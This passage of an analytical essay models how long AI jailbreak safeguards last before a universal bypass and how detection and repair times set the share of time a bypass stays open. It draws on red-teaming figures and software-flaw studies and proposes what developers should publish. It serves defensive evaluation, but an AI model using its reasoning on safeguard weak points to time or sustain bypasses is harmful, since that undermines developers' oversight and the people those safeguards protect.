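The model fits these results well if the discovery rate rises by 54% after the first flaw and is otherwise constant. The median ratio is then 1.54, and the first wait is longer in 61% of cases (1.54/2.54). A constant rate is therefore wrong for software, but not by much. If the seven-hour figure described attackers already familiar with a safeguard, the same correction would lengthen the wait for ten of them from 0.7 hours to about 1.1, a small change compared with the eightyfold difference between the AISI and Anthropic figures.

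Clark and colleagues think new software is safer at first because attackers aren't yet familiar with it. Of the first flaws reported, 77% also affected earlier versions, so most had gone unreported through at least one release. The ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to that version as when it came from an earlier one. If AI safeguards behave similarly, a developer who reuses most of an old classifier gives attackers a head start.

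Some versions had no quiet period because they came out with flaws that were already public. When Clark and colleagues included these cases, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0. Similarly, AISI succeeded in ten minutes with an attack that was already public.

Clark and colleagues suggest three reasons why the second flaw tends to come sooner. It may resemble the first, the tools that found the first may also help find the second, or news of the first may attract more attackers. Similar flaws and reusable tools would raise r, while more attackers would raise N, but the study doesn't separate these effects. It also uses disclosure dates, and some attackers may have known about a flaw long before it became public, so part of the quiet period could be a delay in reporting.

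Records from many safeguards could show the opposite pattern, with the risk of a break seeming to fall with age. If half of all safeguards last one day on average and the other half last 100 days, each with a constant risk of being broken, nearly all those still unbroken after ten days are the stronger kind. The average remaining time until a break therefore rises from about 50 days to about 100, even though no safeguard has become stronger.

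### Adding repair

Researchers have mostly studied whether attacks succeed, and much less often how quickly defenders recover. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that defenses for image classifiers should also be resilient. Under their definition, a defense may perform somewhat worse when a new attack appears, but it must recover within a set time, keep blocking older attacks, and keep classifying ordinary images accurately.

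Recovery time is easy to add to the estimate. If attackers take f days on average to find a bypass and the developer takes c days to close it, each cycle lasts f + c days, and

Share of time with a bypass open = c/(f + c)

If attackers take 10 days to find each new bypass and defenders take 2 days to close it, a bypass is open for 2 days out of every 12, or about 17% of the time.

| Days to find | Days to close | Share of time open |
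|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 20 | 2 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 2 | 29% |
| 10 | 4 | 29% |

Doubling the time it takes to find a bypass helps as much as halving the time it takes to close it. In this example, though, cutting just one day from the repair lowers the share from 17% to 9%, and the developer would have to make attackers' search take ten days longer to get the same reduction.

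This reverses if a bypass takes 2 days to find and 10 to close, which leaves one open 83% of the time. Making the search a day longer lowers that to 77%, while making the repair a day shorter lowers it only to 82%. A developer should therefore work on the shorter of the two times, assuming that adding a day to the search is about as hard as cutting a day from the repair.

The time to close a bypass also includes the time the developer takes to notice it. If noticing takes 20 days and repair takes 2, the bypass is open 69% of the time, and halving the repair time only lowers this to 68%. A company that advertises two-day repairs may be leaving out most of the time the bypass is open.

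In the software experiments, attackers got around perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of the repairs that had passed their first test. If two-fifths of repairs fail immediately and each new repair takes another two days, the average time to close a bypass rises from 2 days to 3.3, and the share of time a bypass is open rises from 17% to 25%.

The formula assumes that attackers stop searching while a bypass is open. If they keep finding others at the same rate, at least one is open 18% of the time in the original example, close to the formula's 17%. But if each bypass takes 22 days to close, at least one is open 89% of the time, not the 69% the formula gives, so the formula is too optimistic when repair is slow.

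The first-bypass model can estimate how long it takes to find a bypass. If ten independent attackers each worked two hours a day, they would work a total of 20 hours a day.

| Average effort needed | Average wait | Share open with two-day repair | Days open in the first year with no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 8 hours | 85% | nearly all 365 |
| 570 hours | 28 days | 7% | about 337 |

In this example, a fixed safeguard lasts between eight hours and a month before its first universal jailbreak. If repairs take two days, the stronger safeguard holds 93% of the time. Without repairs, it is open for most of the year, much like the weaker one. The 570 hours is a lower limit for Anthropic's testers, so the stronger safeguard could last longer against similar people or fail sooner against experts. The eight-hour and one-month estimates would shrink in proportion if there were more independent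 attackers.

### What developers would have to publish

Developers could replace most of these assumptions with records they are in a good position to keep.

| What to record | What it would replace |
|---|---|
| Attempts, including failures | The assumption of a constant rate |
| Effort, with each attacker's skill, tools and inside information | The seven-hour average and the number of equal attackers |
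| Time from release to the first bypass, or time so far without one | The exponential curve |
| Time from the first use of a bypass to its detection | The assumption that developers notice at once |
| Time from detection to a tested repair | The two days |
| Recurrence of the same or a similar bypass | The assumption that repairs hold |

Cunningham and colleagues already publish some of this. They count a vulnerability as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions that they score as at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system, or one per 53,000, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the system that reads replies and requests together, or one per 113,000.

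Publishing the counts as well as the rates lets readers judge whether the difference could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries should have produced about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. These counts are therefore weak evidence that the newer system is stronger, though it may well be.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) offers a useful way to measure survival in attempts. It counts how many attack strategies a tester tries before the first one works, then plots the chance that a model has survived each number of strategies. Models that survive every strategy stay in the data, which avoids the bias of averaging only over successful attacks. The plot would also show when two models are broken equally often in the end but one takes far more strategies to break. It would also test the assumption of a constant rate,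 under which the chance of survival would fall by the same proportion with each new strategy.

A record of attackers' effort should include what they knew. OpenAI showed AISI's testers the exact wording of its policies, its monitoring system's reasoning and real-time classifier verdicts. AISI often needed only hours, but real attackers would probably have needed longer because they would not have had that information.

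Developers also need to agree on what counts as a bypass before they can time the first one. SecurityWeek reported that when someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The first bypass either happened that day or hadn't happened yet, depending on whose definition is used. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. It is working on a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions a common rating system that OpenAI is developing with industry partners. If these efforts produce two different scales, the records still won't be comparable.

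A product's age also matters in any comparison. Microsoft credited its secure-development program with a drop in reported flaws from 119 in Windows XP to 66 in Windows Vista, which was in its first year. Clark and colleagues point out that XP had been out for six years by then. XP had only 28 reported flaws in its own first year.

Detection and repair times may be the hardest records to obtain. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, set their own timelines for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on reports. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, so it has better access than most researchers. Developers may also have a good reason not to publish repair times immediately, because attackers could use them to estimate how long a jailbreak will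 keep working. Publishing them a few months later would avoid most of that risk.

OpenAI says it reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that its safeguards still block them. This detects the return of an old attack but not a new variation on it. A better record would also show how often testers got around each fix when they could change the attack.

Just ten waits averaging seven hours would narrow the range for the true average from 2–280 hours to about 4–15 hours, provided the safeguards were comparable and the rate was constant.
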